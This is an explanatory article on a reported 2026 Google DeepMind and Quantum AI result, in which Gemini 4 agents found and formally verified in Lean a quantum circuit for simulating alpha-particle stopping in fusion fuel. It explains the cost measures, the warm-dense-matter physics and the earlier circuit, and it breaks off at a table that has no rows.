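# The Gemini 4 agents' 11.8-fold cheaper quantum circuit for fusion simulation

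## What was announced, and the terms needed to follow it

In November 2026, Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and its quantum-computing group, Google Quantum AI, published a new quantum circuit for a calculation in fusion physics. A quantum circuit is a program for a quantum computer, written as a list of elementary operations. This one simulates an alpha particle (a helium nucleus, which fusion reactions in hydrogen fuel produce at high energy) moving through hot, compressed hydrogen. Physicists could use repeated runs to estimate the hydrogen's stopping power, the rate at which it absorbs the particle's kinetic energy. Teams of AI agents built on Google's Gemini 4 model found the circuit and proved that it performs the simulation with the stated computing resources. Their proof passed Lean, a programming language and proof checker that accepts a proof only if every step follows.

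*Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) measures the resources needed for one run by multiplying the number of error-corrected qubits in the circuit by the number of T gates, a kind of operation that is resource-intensive on error-corrected machines. The product is 4.59 × 10¹⁴ for the new circuit and 5.42 × 10¹⁵ for the earlier one, an 11.8-fold reduction. The number of qubits alone fell from 5,650 to 4,338. The team calculated the older product from a 2024 study by Nicholas Rubin and colleagues, which had estimated the resources for the same simulation. Rubin is also one of the new paper's 25 authors.

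The paper first appeared on 9 November 2026, and a third version followed on 17 November. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026) announced the work on DeepMind's website on 23 November in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*. The body of the paper gives the fusion saving as 11.8 times, which the abstract rounds to 12. The paper also reports savings on four other problems: computing the arcsine function (290 times), searching an unsorted list with many queries at once (up to 2.57 times), simulating a light-driven reaction in a molecule (8.22 times) and estimating the energies of a drug-metabolising enzyme (2.49 times).

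### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each either 0 or 1. A quantum computer stores it in qubits, which can exist in a combination of states at once, called a superposition (Anthropic, *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude*, 2026). The state of one qubit has two weights, one on 0 and one on 1. Two qubits have four weights, on 00, 01, 10 and 11, and each further qubit doubles the number. The fusion circuit uses 3,948 qubits just to hold the moving particles. To store all the weights for those qubits, a conventional computer would need 2³⁹⁴⁸ numbers, a count with nearly 1,200 digits.

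Measuring the qubits yields only a single string of 0s and 1s, so the weights can't be read directly. The probability of getting a particular string depends on the size of its weight. Each weight is a complex number, which has a direction (its phase) as well as a size, so weights can reinforce or cancel each other when a circuit combines them. Quantum algorithms get their power from arranging these cancellations.

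A gate is an elementary operation that changes the weights, usually on one, two or three qubits. The T gate acts on one qubit, leaving the weight on 0 unchanged and rotating the phase of the weight on 1 by 45 degrees. The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. This makes it the quantum counterpart of logical AND, and circuits for addition, multiplication and comparison rely on it heavily.

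A circuit is an ordered sequence of gates, and quantum programs differ from ordinary ones in ways that increase the resources they need. Gu, Kemeny and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, point out that a circuit working on data in superposition cannot read an intermediate value and then run only the instructions needed for that value. The sequence has to contain every alternative, and each one adds gates even if it matters for only a few inputs. The computation must also be reversible. A circuit cannot overwrite a number it no longer needs, because the leftover information would stay entangled with the answer and spoil the cancellations.

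An ancilla qubit is an extra qubit that a circuit uses as working space. It starts at zero, holds a temporary value and must return to zero by the end. In the fusion result, the entire drop in qubits comes from using fewer ancillas. The older circuit and the new one both use 3,948 qubits for the particles, but the older one also uses 1,702 ancillas and the new one 390.

### Logical qubits, and why T gates are the ones to count

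All these qubit counts refer to logical qubits. Physical qubits are extremely sensitive to outside disturbance, so quantum error correction spreads the state of each logical qubit over many physical ones and checks them repeatedly for signs of error, without reading out the state itself. Quanta Magazine's *Quantum Computers Cross Critical Error Threshold* traces the method to theoretical work of the 1990s.

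The number of physical qubits this takes depends on the code, the scheme for spreading the information. In an illustration in Google's *AlphaQubit tackles one of quantum computing’s biggest challenges*, nine physical qubits in a three-by-three grid form one logical qubit, and eight more perform the checks. Other codes use fewer physical qubits per logical qubit. Potter (2026), in *Real-time decoding of quantum kirigami for fast computation with a high-rate code*, reports a demonstration on a 98-qubit processor with a code that holds 8 logical qubits in 30 physical ones. Both codes are small and give modest protection. One run of the new fusion circuit contains about a hundred billion T gates, so errors would have to be far rarer than codes this small allow, and each of the 4,338 logical qubits would need correspondingly more hardware.

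Error correction also makes some gates need far more resources than others. Clifford gates, which need less, include the gate that flips a qubit and the gate that flips one qubit depending on the state of another. Shirobokov and colleagues assume a machine that uses the surface code, a flat grid layout like the one in Google's illustration. On such a machine, the control software can handle many Clifford gates by bookkeeping alone and fold the rest into measurements that the machine makes anyway. A circuit made only of Clifford gates would be of little use, however, because an ordinary computer can simulate it efficiently.

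The T gate supplies what Clifford gates lack, but for each T gate the machine must prepare a separate qubit in a special "magic state", refine that state until it is nearly free of error, and then use it up. The Quantum Insider's *Quantum Optimization Gets an AI Boost with AlphaTensor-Quantum* (2025) calls T gates the most computationally demanding component of quantum algorithms. AlphaTensor-Quantum was an earlier attempt to use AI to reduce their number. The fusion paper follows the usual practice of counting only T gates and leaving out Clifford gates.

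Each Toffoli gate counts as four T gates, the number needed to write the AND of two qubits into a clean ancilla. Erasing the result takes no T gates, because the machine can measure the ancilla and correct any side effect with Clifford gates. The comparison needs this conversion because the 2024 study's operations are counted in Toffoli gates. Its circuit uses an average of 2.40 × 10¹¹ Toffoli gates per run, or 9.59 × 10¹¹ T gates.

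### The task: time evolution under a Hamiltonian

The Hamiltonian is the mathematical object that gives a system's energy and determines how the system changes in time. For the fusion problem it is a long sum. Some terms give the kinetic energy of each moving particle, and others the electrical attraction or repulsion between pairs of particles. Physicists write the Hamiltonian as *H*. If a system starts in the state ψ, its state after a time *t* is

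e^(−i*Ht*) ψ.

This change is called time evolution, and the circuit's only task is to simulate it. The circuit starts with qubits that encode the initial state of the electrons and the alpha particle, and must leave those qubits encoding the particles' state after time *t*.

It does so approximately. The problem statement that the researchers wrote in Lean allows a distance of up to 0.01 between the circuit's final state and the exact one, which keeps the probability of any measurement result within one percentage point of its true value. A circuit has to meet this tolerance for every starting state that obeys the quantum rules for identical electrons, not just on average. It also has to return its ancillas to zero within the same tolerance.

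The simulated times are very short, from 1 to 10 atomic units. Ten atomic units is about a quarter of a femtosecond, and a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second. Simulating longer times takes more gates. Calculating one stopping power takes 500 runs, fifty at each of ten times, so the gate count "per run" is an average over runs of different lengths. The team averages the older circuit's count in the same way, and comparing the totals would give the same ratio of 11.8. The count leaves out preparing the starting state and reading out the result, which the team considers negligible compared with the evolution itself.

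### Spacetime cost

The headline figure refers to spacetime cost, which is the peak number of logical qubits the circuit uses multiplied by its number of T gates. A circuit with 100 qubits and 1,000 T gates has a spacetime cost of 100,000, as does one with 200 qubits and 500 T gates.

The name reflects what each factor represents. If a machine executes T gates at a steady rate, their number determines how long the run takes, and the number of logical qubits determines how large the machine must be. Multiplying the two also avoids some misleading comparisons. A designer can often cut T gates by adding many ancillas, or save a few ancillas by repeatedly recomputing the same value, and one of these changes would look like an improvement if only gates or only qubits were counted.

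The table below gives the figures from Shirobokov and colleagues for the fusion circuit. The ratios in the last column are calculated from their counts.

| | Earlier circuit | New circuit | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | 5,650 | 4,338 | 1.3 times |
| T gates per run (average) | 9.59 × 10¹¹ | 1.06 × 10¹¹ | 9.1 times |
| Spacetime cost per run | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |

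Most of the gain therefore comes from using fewer gates. If the T gates are performed one after another, a run would take about a ninth of the time, on a machine about three quarters of the size, so the headline figure does not mean that the circuit runs 11.8 times faster.

The product is also a convention that may not match how real hardware behaves. A computer that prepares many magic states in parallel can finish sooner than its T count suggests, but it needs extra qubits to do so. Some codes use fewer resources for idle qubits than for working ones, which the product ignores. According to the paper's outlook, early machines will probably be shorter of qubits than of gates. On such a machine, the modest 1.3 in the first row would matter more than it does in the product. Since both factors went down, the new circuit is better under any measure that rises with each of them, though the size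 of the improvement depends on the measure.

### A proved count, not a run

No quantum computer has run this circuit. The figure of 4.59 × 10¹⁴ is the number of logical qubits multiplied by the number of operations, and it rests on a mathematical proof. The proof works at the level of individual gates and also covers the accuracy of the time evolution. When the next gates depend on the measurement of an ancilla, the proof counts the outcome that requires the most T gates, so an actual run could use fewer T gates than counted but never more. The team instead calculated the older figure from the resource estimates that Rubin and colleagues published.

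The claims about the circuit have to rest on proof because nobody can run it. Conventional computers cannot simulate a general circuit of this size, and today's quantum computers are too small to run it. Anthropic says existing machines have hundreds to thousands of physical qubits. Rojas (2026), in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, reported a calculation on 70 logical qubits in early December 2026, about a sixtieth of what the fusion circuit needs. Google stressed that the results show only that the algorithms need fewer resources, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026).

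## The physics question: how fusion fuel slows alpha particles

The usual fusion fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. When a deuterium nucleus fuses with a tritium nucleus, they produce a neutron and an alpha particle. The neutron carries about four fifths of the energy and mostly escapes. The alpha particle starts with about 3.5 million electronvolts (MeV). An electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. Because the alpha particle is charged, it pulls on the electrons it passes and can lose all of its energy inside the fuel.

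In inertial-confinement fusion, lasers or another driver compress a small target of this fuel until a central region, the hot spot, is hot enough for fusion to begin. Only the fuel's inertia holds it together, so the reactions have to spread before the target flies apart. The hot spot loses heat by radiating, warming the colder fuel around it and expanding. The fuel ignites only if its alpha particles deposit enough energy in it to outweigh those losses. Then it gets hotter, fuses faster and makes more alpha particles, a process called self-heating.

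The farther an alpha particle travels before it stops, the less of its energy stays in the hot spot. In *An Enhanced RPA-LDA Model for Ion Stopping Power*, Mehlhorn, Gu and Golovkin (2026) simulated 3.5 MeV alpha particles in a uniform hot spot with a density of 100 grams per cubic centimetre and a temperature of 10,000 eV (about 116 million degrees Celsius). The particles travelled about 8 micrometres. A hot spot with that radius kept about 70% of their energy, and a smaller one would keep less.

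### Stopping power and its use

Physicists usually express stopping power as the energy that a particle loses per unit of distance:

S = −dE/dx,

where E is the particle's kinetic energy and x is the distance it has travelled. Energy divided by distance is a force, so S is also the average force that slows the particle. Kononov, White and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility of real-time time-dependent density functional theory calculations of electronic stopping power*, studied an alpha particle of about 2.5 MeV in hydrogen as dense as water, at 2 eV. Most of their results are close to 30 eV per ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), which is about 0.3 MeV per micrometre.

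Stopping power changes as the particle slows. A very fast particle passes each electron too quickly to give it much energy. At lower speeds each encounter lasts longer, and the stopping power rises to a maximum, called the Bragg peak, when the particle moves about as fast as the electrons. Below that speed the stopping power falls again. A new alpha particle moves at about 6 atomic units of speed (one is about 2,200 kilometres per second), well above the peak, so it passes through the peak as it slows to rest. The particle deposits most of its energy at speeds near the peak, around 1 atomic unit, according to *Nonlinear effects in light-ion stopping powers within real-time time-dependent density functional theory* (Kononov, Hentschel and colleagues, 2025).

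Theory is also weakest at the peak, even in cold metal. *Modeling stopping power of ions in plasmas using parametric potentials* (2025) tests Bethe's formula, the standard one for fast particles, on protons in cold aluminium. With corrections, the formula works above about 0.3 MeV but fails below that.

Target designers need stopping power as an input to larger simulations, which treat the fuel as a fluid and solve equations for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy. *Review of the second charged-particle transport coefficient code comparison workshop* (Stanek, Kononov and colleagues, 2024) explains that there are more unknowns than equations until someone supplies properties of the material, such as its viscosity and conductivity. Stopping power determines how much alpha-particle energy the simulation adds to each part of the fuel. The program looks it up in a table by temperature,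 density and particle speed, or computes it from a quick formula as it runs. Researchers use the same simulations to interpret experiments, so an error in stopping power can distort both the design of a target and the explanation of why it failed. The Gemini 4 agents' circuit concerns only this input. It does not simulate a whole implosion, a reactor or the magnetically confined plasma in Google DeepMind's *Bringing AI to the next generation of fusion energy* (2025), which describes separate work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems.

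### Warm dense matter

Before the fuel ignites, it passes through warm dense matter, the hot, compressed state between solid and plasma. Much of the material can spend most of its time in this state, depending on the target and the driver, according to *Quantum computation of stopping power for inertial fusion target design* (Rubin, Berry and colleagues, 2023). The earlier circuit comes from this study, which appeared in a journal in 2024.

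Two ratios show why the state is hard to describe:

Γ = e²/(a k_B T) and Θ = k_B T/E_F.

Γ is the ratio of the electrical energy between neighbouring particles, a typical distance *a* apart, to their thermal energy k_B T. In a thin, hot plasma Γ is tiny, so physicists can treat the forces between particles as a small correction. Θ is the ratio of the thermal energy to the Fermi energy E_F, which electrons have even at zero temperature because no two can occupy the same quantum state. When Θ is large, electrons behave much like classical particles, and when it is close to zero, temperature has little effect on them. Mehlhorn and colleagues define the difficult region as Γ above about 0.1 and Θ below about 10. For hydrogen as dense as water at 2 eV, the formulas give Γ as roughly 10 and Θ as roughly 0.08, so neither the forces between particles nor the quantum behaviour of the electrons is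 a small correction.

### Why measurements are few

Decades of experiments have filled tables of stopping powers for cold materials. According to Rubin and colleagues, such an experiment needs a uniform sample, a beam of particles with nearly equal energies and a spectrometer that can detect a small energy loss. Only a few specialised facilities can make warm dense samples, and only infrequently. The samples are uneven and short-lived. In one carbon experiment, the protons reached the foil about a tenth of a billionth of a second after the laser switched on. Researchers also have to work out the sample's temperature and density at that moment. They record the total energy lost across the uneven sample, while a theory predicts the rate of loss at one temperature and density.

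Estimates of how strongly a material stops particles can depend heavily on uncertain conditions. In the 1980s, researchers at Sandia National Laboratories measured how much more strongly aluminium stopped protons once an intense ion beam had heated it. Mehlhorn and colleagues recalculated the increase and found that it more than doubled if each aluminium atom had lost an average of nine electrons instead of seven.

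The same paper's model agrees fairly well with measurements for fast particles. In a 2015 experiment that the paper uses as a test, protons of 14.7 MeV lost 2.72 MeV in a cold beryllium foil and between 2.85 and 2.98 MeV in one heated to 32 eV. The model gives 2.87 and 2.97 MeV with no adjustment, which is about 5% too high for the cold foil and within the measured range for the heated one.

For slower particles, *Ion stopping from bound and free electrons in plasmas* (2026) identifies only one experiment that has measured stopping near the Bragg peak in warm dense matter, using protons and laser-heated carbon. The overall stopping power fell as the carbon heated up, and no existing model matched this result. The paper's own calculation gives nearly the same stopping power per unit of density through most of the sample, and a higher one at the hot, thin edges. *Roadmap for warm dense matter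 physics* (2025) reports that, among a variety of models, time-dependent density functional theory, the most detailed method in common use, gives the predictions closest to the experimental data. It adds that the differing trends with rising temperature remain unreconciled.

Mehlhorn and colleagues, whose model grew out of the 1980s programme at Sandia, object that researchers have overlooked older experiments in a similar regime. At the US Naval Research Laboratory, heating the target increased the energy lost by deuterium nuclei by about 40% in aluminium and 45% in the plastic Mylar. In the Sandia experiment, which used protons, the increases were about 100% in aluminium and 50% in nickel. Heating raised the stopping power in these experiments but lowered it in the carbon experiment. The materials, temperatures and particle speeds all differed, so the results may not conflict, but none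 settles what happens in hydrogen.

The measurements closest to fusion fuel come from experiments at the Omega laser, published in 2019. The plasma reached electron densities similar to that of the 2 eV hydrogen above, but was about a thousand times hotter. The measured stopping power near the peak was higher than a standard theory of electron stopping predicted. Mehlhorn and colleagues matched three of the four measured points after adding collisions between the particle and the plasma's nuclei, which raised the calculated stopping power by about 12% at the lowest speed.

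In June 2026, *Observation of stopping power reduction at strong ion-plasma coupling* reported an experiment in which carbon ions of about 7 MeV each crossed a foam that X-rays had heated to about 17 eV. The team measured each beam's energy loss and charge in the same shot, which removes a common source of doubt because stopping power depends strongly on charge. The team found reduced stopping power when an ion's pull on the electrons is too strong for the usual theory. But the plasma was dilute, with about 1,500 times fewer electrons per unit of volume than hydrogen as dense as water.

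### Four families of model

Because there are so few experiments, researchers often check one model against another. Rubin and colleagues sort the models into four families, all of which run on ordinary computers.

Classical and semiclassical models treat stopping as collisions between charged particles, with at most limited quantum corrections. They are fast enough to use inside a fusion simulation but lose accuracy when the electrons' quantum behaviour becomes important. Mehlhorn and colleagues compared their model with the Brown–Preston–Singleton formula, which uses classical statistics, for alpha particles in deuterium and tritium at 1,000 eV. At 10 grams per cubic centimetre, the two agree within a few percent. Their model predicts 9% less stopping than the formula at 1,000 grams per cubic centimetre and 40% less at 5,000, because at high density many of the states a collision could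 push an electron into are already full.

Electron-gas models replace the nuclei with a smooth background of positive charge. Most assume that the electrons' response is proportional to the particle's charge, which leads to a formula that Kononov and colleagues use as their reference:

S(v) = (2Z²/πv²) ∫₀^∞ (dk/k) ∫₀^(kv) ω Im[−1/ε(k,ω)] dω.

Here Z is the particle's charge, v is its speed, and ε(k,ω) describes how the electrons respond to a disturbance of wavenumber k (a larger k means a shorter wavelength) and frequency ω. Because of the Z² factor, an alpha particle, with charge 2, should lose energy four times as fast as a proton at the same speed. Some of these models produce very accurate reference data for a uniform gas, but they omit the direct interaction between electrons and individual nuclei, which matters in warm dense matter.

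Average-atom models calculate how electrons are spread around the nucleus of a single representative atom, apply an electron-gas formula at each distance from the nucleus and add up the results. This approach makes it practical to fill tables for many temperatures and densities. The models leave out the arrangement of neighbouring atoms, and the version that Mehlhorn and colleagues use needs a few settings fitted to measurements in cold materials.

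Detailed multi-atom models simulate hundreds of atoms at explicit positions and follow the electrons as the alpha particle moves among them. They include the most physics, so researchers use them to calibrate the average-atom and classical models. But they need far more computing time, so researchers can run them for only a few conditions.

### Time-dependent density functional theory

The leading multi-atom method is time-dependent density functional theory, or TDDFT. It avoids storing the joint quantum state of all the electrons by following their density n(**r**,t), the average number of electrons per unit of volume at each place and time. Kononov, Nguyen and Baczewski (2025), in *Real-time time-dependent density functional theory for high-energy density physics*, set out the equations. A set of one-electron waves φ_j, called orbitals, changes in time according to

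i ∂φ_j/∂t = (−½∇² + V_ext + V_H[n] + V_XC[n]) φ_j,

and the density is the sum of |φ_j|² over all the orbitals, each weighted by how full it is at the given temperature. The first term on the right gives the kinetic energy. V_ext is the pull of the nuclei and the moving particle, and V_H is the average electrical repulsion from all the electrons. V_XC, the exchange-correlation term, has to correct for everything that this average leaves out, such as the way electrons avoid one another.

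This is a mean-field method, meaning that each orbital responds to the overall electron density and not to the positions of individual electrons. A theorem by Runge and Gross shows that the right V_XC would still give the exact density. Nobody knows the general form of V_XC, so practical calculations use approximations that depend only on the density at or very near each point at the same instant.

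To calculate a stopping power, researchers usually simulate the particle moving in a straight line at constant speed through a box of atoms. They record the force on it, multiply by distance to get the work done, and take the average slope of work against distance. They exclude the first few ångströms because the electrons need time to adjust to the particle.

Some of the error is numerical, and repeating the calculation in different ways helps reveal it. In their 2024 comparison, Kononov and colleagues used four programs to simulate the same alpha particle passing through the same 512 hydrogen atoms. The calculated energy losses were 28.8, 30.9, 31.4 and 23.8 eV per ångström, with the lowest 24% below the highest. Across the study, the particle's path, the size of the box and the treatment of the nuclei had the strongest effects. The path and the box were the same here, so the treatment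 of the nuclei is the most likely cause of the spread. The program with the lowest result replaced the sharp pull near each nucleus with an especially smooth substitute.

Errors in V_XC are harder to detect. Switching between two common approximations barely changed the average stopping power in the same study, but the two are similar and could share an error. A chemist calculating the energy of a small molecule can use a series of increasingly exact methods and check that the answer converges. TDDFT has no such series, which Rubin and colleagues describe as a notorious difficulty, especially for electrons far from equilibrium, as they are in every stopping calculation. Shirobokov and colleagues conclude that no classical method for the problem is both efficient and systematically improvable, which is why they turn to a quantum computer.

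TDDFT is also slow. Rubin and colleagues estimate that first-principles stopping calculations in warm dense matter use at least hundreds of millions of processor hours a year. A single processor would need more than 11,000 years to run for a hundred million hours. Higher temperatures partly fill more orbitals, and the program has to follow each one. *Collisional stopping power of ions in warm dense matter* (2025) states that computing time grows with the cube of the temperature, so a calculation takes eight times as long when the temperature doubles. In their 2025 study of aluminium, Kononov and colleagues accepted an estimated error of up to 14% for the slowest alpha particles, because reducing it would have occupied the whole Crossroads supercomputer at Los Alamos for about half a day.

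### How far the models disagree

At the 2023 workshop that Stanek and colleagues reviewed, several TDDFT calculations and two average-atom models gave similar stopping powers for alpha particles moving through hydrogen faster than the speed at which stopping power peaks. Viscosity predictions at the same workshop differed roughly tenfold, so stopping power is among the better-understood properties of this kind of matter.

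The predictions differ more near the peak. For alpha particles in carbon at 10 grams per cubic centimetre and 2 eV, Mehlhorn and colleagues find that three average-atom models, including their own, give values 20–30% higher than TDDFT. They suspect the cause is the average-atom approach as a whole. Different forms of TDDFT can also disagree. *Collisional stopping power of ions in warm dense matter* reports that, for deuterium nuclei moving through warm dense deuterium, a faster, orbital-free version matches the standard one away from the peak but not at it.

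Part of the gap comes from the Z² rule. Kononov and colleagues tested it by simulating particles with different charges, including fractional charges that do not exist in nature. At high speed, an alpha particle lost energy about four times as fast as a proton, as the rule predicts. Near and below the peak, effects that the rule omits changed the stopping power by about 10%. One such effect is that a slow alpha particle captures electrons, which cancel some of its charge.

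Researchers disagree about whether such differences matter for ignition. Mehlhorn and colleagues argue that they matter little. Alpha particles start throughout the hot spot and travel in every direction, so the peaks in their individual tracks blur together. When they replaced the true curve with a constant stopping power, the share of energy that stayed in the hot spot changed by only a few percent. They also take ignition at the National Ignition Facility in California as a sign that current models of dense deuterium-tritium plasma are adequate.

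The constant-stopping test, however, covers only part of the question. It kept the distance the particles travel fixed, but a real error near the peak would change it. The test also concerned a hot spot at 10,000 eV, while the largest disagreements, according to the paper, are in the colder, denser fuel around the hot spot. Alpha particles must heat that fuel for the burn to spread.

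## The earlier quantum calculation and its cost

Rubin and colleagues proposed a way to calculate stopping power without the mean-field approximation of time-dependent density functional theory (TDDFT). A quantum computer would hold the joint state of every electron and the alpha particle and let it evolve, so nobody would have to guess an exchange-correlation term. They posted the proposal as a preprint in August 2023 and published the final version in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June 2024. Most of them worked at Google Quantum AI or Sandia National Laboratories.

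The study presents a design for the calculation and an estimate of the resources it would need. According to its abstract, the calculation would take roughly as many logical qubits as the leading quantum simulations of two much-studied molecules, P450 and FeMoco, but about a hundred times as many Toffoli gates. P450 is an enzyme that metabolises drugs, and FeMoco is a cluster of metal atoms in the enzyme that converts nitrogen to ammonia. Alina Kononov, a co-author at Sandia National Laboratories, says in the lab's *Sandia and Google unleash new possibilities in quantum computing* that current hardware is "still very far" from what such calculations would need.

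### The four steps of the protocol

The calculation prepares a starting state, evolves it, measures the alpha particle's kinetic energy and fits a line to the results.

The starting state has to represent electrons at a particular temperature. An ordinary computer first solves a mean-field model of the hot hydrogen, which gives a list of orbitals and the probability that each is filled. The computer then uses those probabilities to draw a random set of 218 filled orbitals, which the quantum circuit loads. Different runs may start from different draws, so averaging over runs also averages over the thermal motion of the electrons. Unlike a TDDFT simulation, each run contains only 218 orbitals however hot the fuel is, although the ordinary computer still needs the full list.

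The alpha particle starts as a wave packet, a bell-shaped spread of momenta around an intended value. In Rubin and colleagues' example, it moves at about 4 atomic units of speed.

The electrons and the alpha particle then evolve together. In TDDFT, the particle's fixed motion acts on the electrons as an outside force that changes over time, so the Hamiltonian changes too. An ordinary computer handles this easily, but a quantum computer would need a more complicated algorithm. Making the alpha particle part of the quantum state keeps the Hamiltonian constant, and the particle takes up only 24 qubits. Any energy the electrons gain now comes from the alpha particle, which slows down as a real one would.

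In TDDFT, a program can read the force on the particle or the work done on it with almost no extra computation. But a quantum measurement gives a random result, so the number of runs needed depends on how widely the results scatter. Forces are especially hard to estimate this way. Kinetic energy is easier, and the circuit can measure it from the alpha particle's own qubits. The team also tried estimating the energy gained by the electrons, which took about ten times as many samples for comparable precision.

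A TDDFT program can record the energy at thousands of moments in one simulation, but measuring a quantum state disturbs it, so the quantum protocol needs fresh runs for each moment. It uses 50 runs at each of ten evolution times, from 1 to 10 atomic units, for a total of 500. The average of each group of 50 gives one point on a graph of kinetic energy against time. An ordinary computer fits a straight line through the ten points, and dividing the slope by the particle's speed gives the energy lost per unit of distance.

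In the longest run, the alpha particle travels about 40 Bohr radii, or 21 ångströms. If it loses about 30 electronvolts (eV) per ångström, as TDDFT predicts for a slightly faster alpha particle in similar hydrogen, it loses about 600 of its 1.6 million eV in total. Its speed therefore hardly changes, so a straight line is a reasonable fit.

The figure of 50 samples is the least certain number in the protocol. Rubin and colleagues expected 10 to 100 samples to be enough for work on warm dense matter, but they assumed that the wave packet's momentum spread stays nearly constant and that the random starting states require no extra samples. They left a full test to future work. They also considered an algorithm by Kothari and O'Donnell whose error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of times it uses the circuit, rather than to the square root of that number as in ordinary sampling. The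 algorithm has a large overhead, so ordinary sampling needed less computation at the precision they wanted. The algorithm could become the better choice at or below the Bragg peak, where they expected to need more precise energies. The sample count and the choice of sampling method don't affect the 11.8-fold ratio, because both circuits are compared at the same 500 runs.

### What the calculation still approximates

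The calculation holds the target's 216 protons fixed. This is reasonable as long as the protons move much more slowly than the alpha particle. At 2 eV, a typical proton has a speed of about 0.01 atomic units, compared with about 1 for an alpha particle near the Bragg peak. Fixed protons cannot absorb energy, so the calculation covers only the stopping power due to electrons.

The starting state still relies on density functional theory. Preparing the exact thermal state is probably exponentially hard in general, even for a quantum computer, so Rubin and colleagues assume that the mean-field version is close enough. They cite results from path-integral Monte Carlo, a method for matter in equilibrium, which suggest that the mean-field description is often excellent where both methods can be used. A mean-field error can enter at the start but not during the evolution, where TDDFT's approximations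 are hardest to check.

A third approximation smears out the alpha particle's charge. Giving the particle a narrow spread of momentum keeps the energy measurements close together, so fewer runs are needed, but it also gives the particle a wide spread of position. The charge then covers too much space and pulls too weakly on electrons that pass close by. A wave packet as small as a real nucleus, about a hundred-thousandth of a Bohr radius, would need a momentum spread of about 100,000 atomic units, and the measured energies would scatter far too widely.

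The team chose a momentum spread of 6 atomic units, which smears the charge over about 0.17 Bohr radii. To judge the resulting error, they ran TDDFT calculations of a proton in dense deuterium. A grid about as coarse as this smearing changed the stopping power by up to 0.36 eV per ångström relative to a much finer grid. This met the looser of the two accuracy targets they considered, 0.5 eV per ångström, but not the stricter one, 0.1 eV per ångström. They thought the test overstated the error, because the calculations also differed in other ways. A momentum spread about twice as large would reduce the estimated error by almost a factor of 100, but the energy measurements would scatter more.

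### The simulated hydrogen

The model is a cube of hydrogen 13.4 Bohr radii wide, with a density of 1 gram per cubic centimetre. It repeats in every direction, so a particle that leaves through one face comes back through the opposite one. The 218 electrons balance the 216 protons and the alpha particle's charge of 2. The protons need no qubits, because their positions enter the circuit as fixed numbers.

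Each moving particle has its own qubits, which store its momentum in three directions. An electron gets 6 qubits per direction, one for the sign and five for the size, which allows whole-number values from −31 to 31. That makes 63 values per direction, against 53 in the TDDFT grid for the same system. The alpha particle gets 8 qubits per direction, for values from −127 to 127. These record only how far its momentum differs from the starting average, so a modest range is enough. It reaches about ten times the packet's momentum spread on either side. The total is

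3 × (218 × 6 + 8) = 3,948 qubits.

One extra qubit per direction roughly doubles the number of momentum values available, so finer resolution takes few additional qubits. The finer resolution has a much larger effect on the number of gates, through the quantity lambda.

### Lambda and the walk step

A circuit cannot simply apply the Hamiltonian *H* to its qubits. Gates preserve total probability, and *H* in general does not. The standard solution is to write *H* as a weighted sum of operations that a circuit can perform:

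*H* = α₁*H*₁ + α₂*H*₂ + α₃*H*₃ + …

One such operation might raise one electron's momentum and lower another's by the same amount. The circuit absorbs any minus signs into the operations, so every weight α is positive. Lambda (λ) is the sum of the weights. If *H* were 3*A* − 2*B*, λ would be 5, even for states in which the two terms nearly cancel.

The walk step uses this sum in four stages. It first puts a group of ancillas into a superposition of labels, one for each term, in which label *j* has probability αⱼ/λ. It then applies the operation that the label selects. Next it undoes the first stage. The circuit has now applied *H*/λ to the particles in the part of the superposition where the ancillas have returned to zero. Finally, it flips the sign of all the other parts so that later steps can bring them back into use.

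A technique called quantum signal processing combines many walk steps into time evolution. Between the steps, the circuit rotates a single extra qubit by angles that an ordinary computer has worked out in advance. With *N* walk steps, the result is a chosen polynomial in *H*/λ of degree up to *N*. The polynomial has to approximate

e^(−i*Ht*) = e^(−i(λ*t*)(*H*/λ)).

The number of steps grows as λ times *t* because dividing by λ squeezes every energy into the range from −1 to 1. Across that range, the function above goes through about λ*t*/π complete oscillations. A polynomial can change direction only about as many times as its degree, so doubling λ or *t* roughly doubles the degree and the number of steps. Shirobokov and colleagues take the exact count from the 2024 study:

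*N* = λ*t* + ½ · 3^(2/3) · (λ*t*)^(1/3) · [log₂(1/ε)]^(2/3),

where ε is the permitted error. For the longest fusion run, the first term is about 17.4 million steps and the second, with an error of 0.01, about 950. Greater accuracy therefore adds almost nothing, and the work depends on λ, *t* and the number of gates in each step.

One step of the older circuit takes 24,980 Toffoli gates. About two thirds of these only move data, according to Rubin and colleagues' formula. The circuit calculates each interaction in one set of qubits, so it must swap the two selected electrons in and later swap them out. The choice of electrons depends on a superposition, so the circuit needs conditional swaps for all 218. The team thought this part was unlikely to improve much without a change of method.

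The basic procedure for preparing the weights for the electrical interactions succeeds only about a quarter of the time. A single round of amplitude amplification, which strengthens the successful part of a superposition, brings the success rate close to 100%. This makes each step longer but keeps λ lower, and it reduced the total amount of computation for every system in the study.

### How the baseline adds up

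For the fusion system, λ is 1,744,784 hartree. A hartree is the atomic unit of energy, about 27.2 eV. λ is about 30 times the alpha particle's kinetic energy at the simulated speed, but it does not measure how much energy the system contains.

Most of it comes from pairs of particles. In terms of momentum, the electrical interaction is a sum over every amount of momentum ν that two particles can exchange. Electron momenta run from −31 to 31, so exchanges run from −62 to 62 in each of three directions, which gives nearly two million possibilities. For one pair of unit charges in a box of width *L*, the weights add up to

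Σ 1/(π*L*|ν|²) = 22.53 hartree.

Two unit charges would have to be only about 0.04 Bohr radii apart to have this much interaction energy. Neighbouring particles in this hydrogen are typically more than one Bohr radius apart, so their interaction energy is less than 1 hartree. Adding the weights without letting any cancel is like assuming that every pair is almost touching at once.

The 218 × 216 = 47,088 electron–proton pairs contribute about 1.06 million hartree to λ, and the 23,653 electron–electron pairs contribute about 533,000. Together they make up 91.4% of λ. The rest comes from kinetic energy and the alpha particle's interactions.

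The average evolution time over the ten values is 5.5 atomic units, and the baseline follows from a chain of multiplications:

| Quantity, averaged per run | Calculation | Result |
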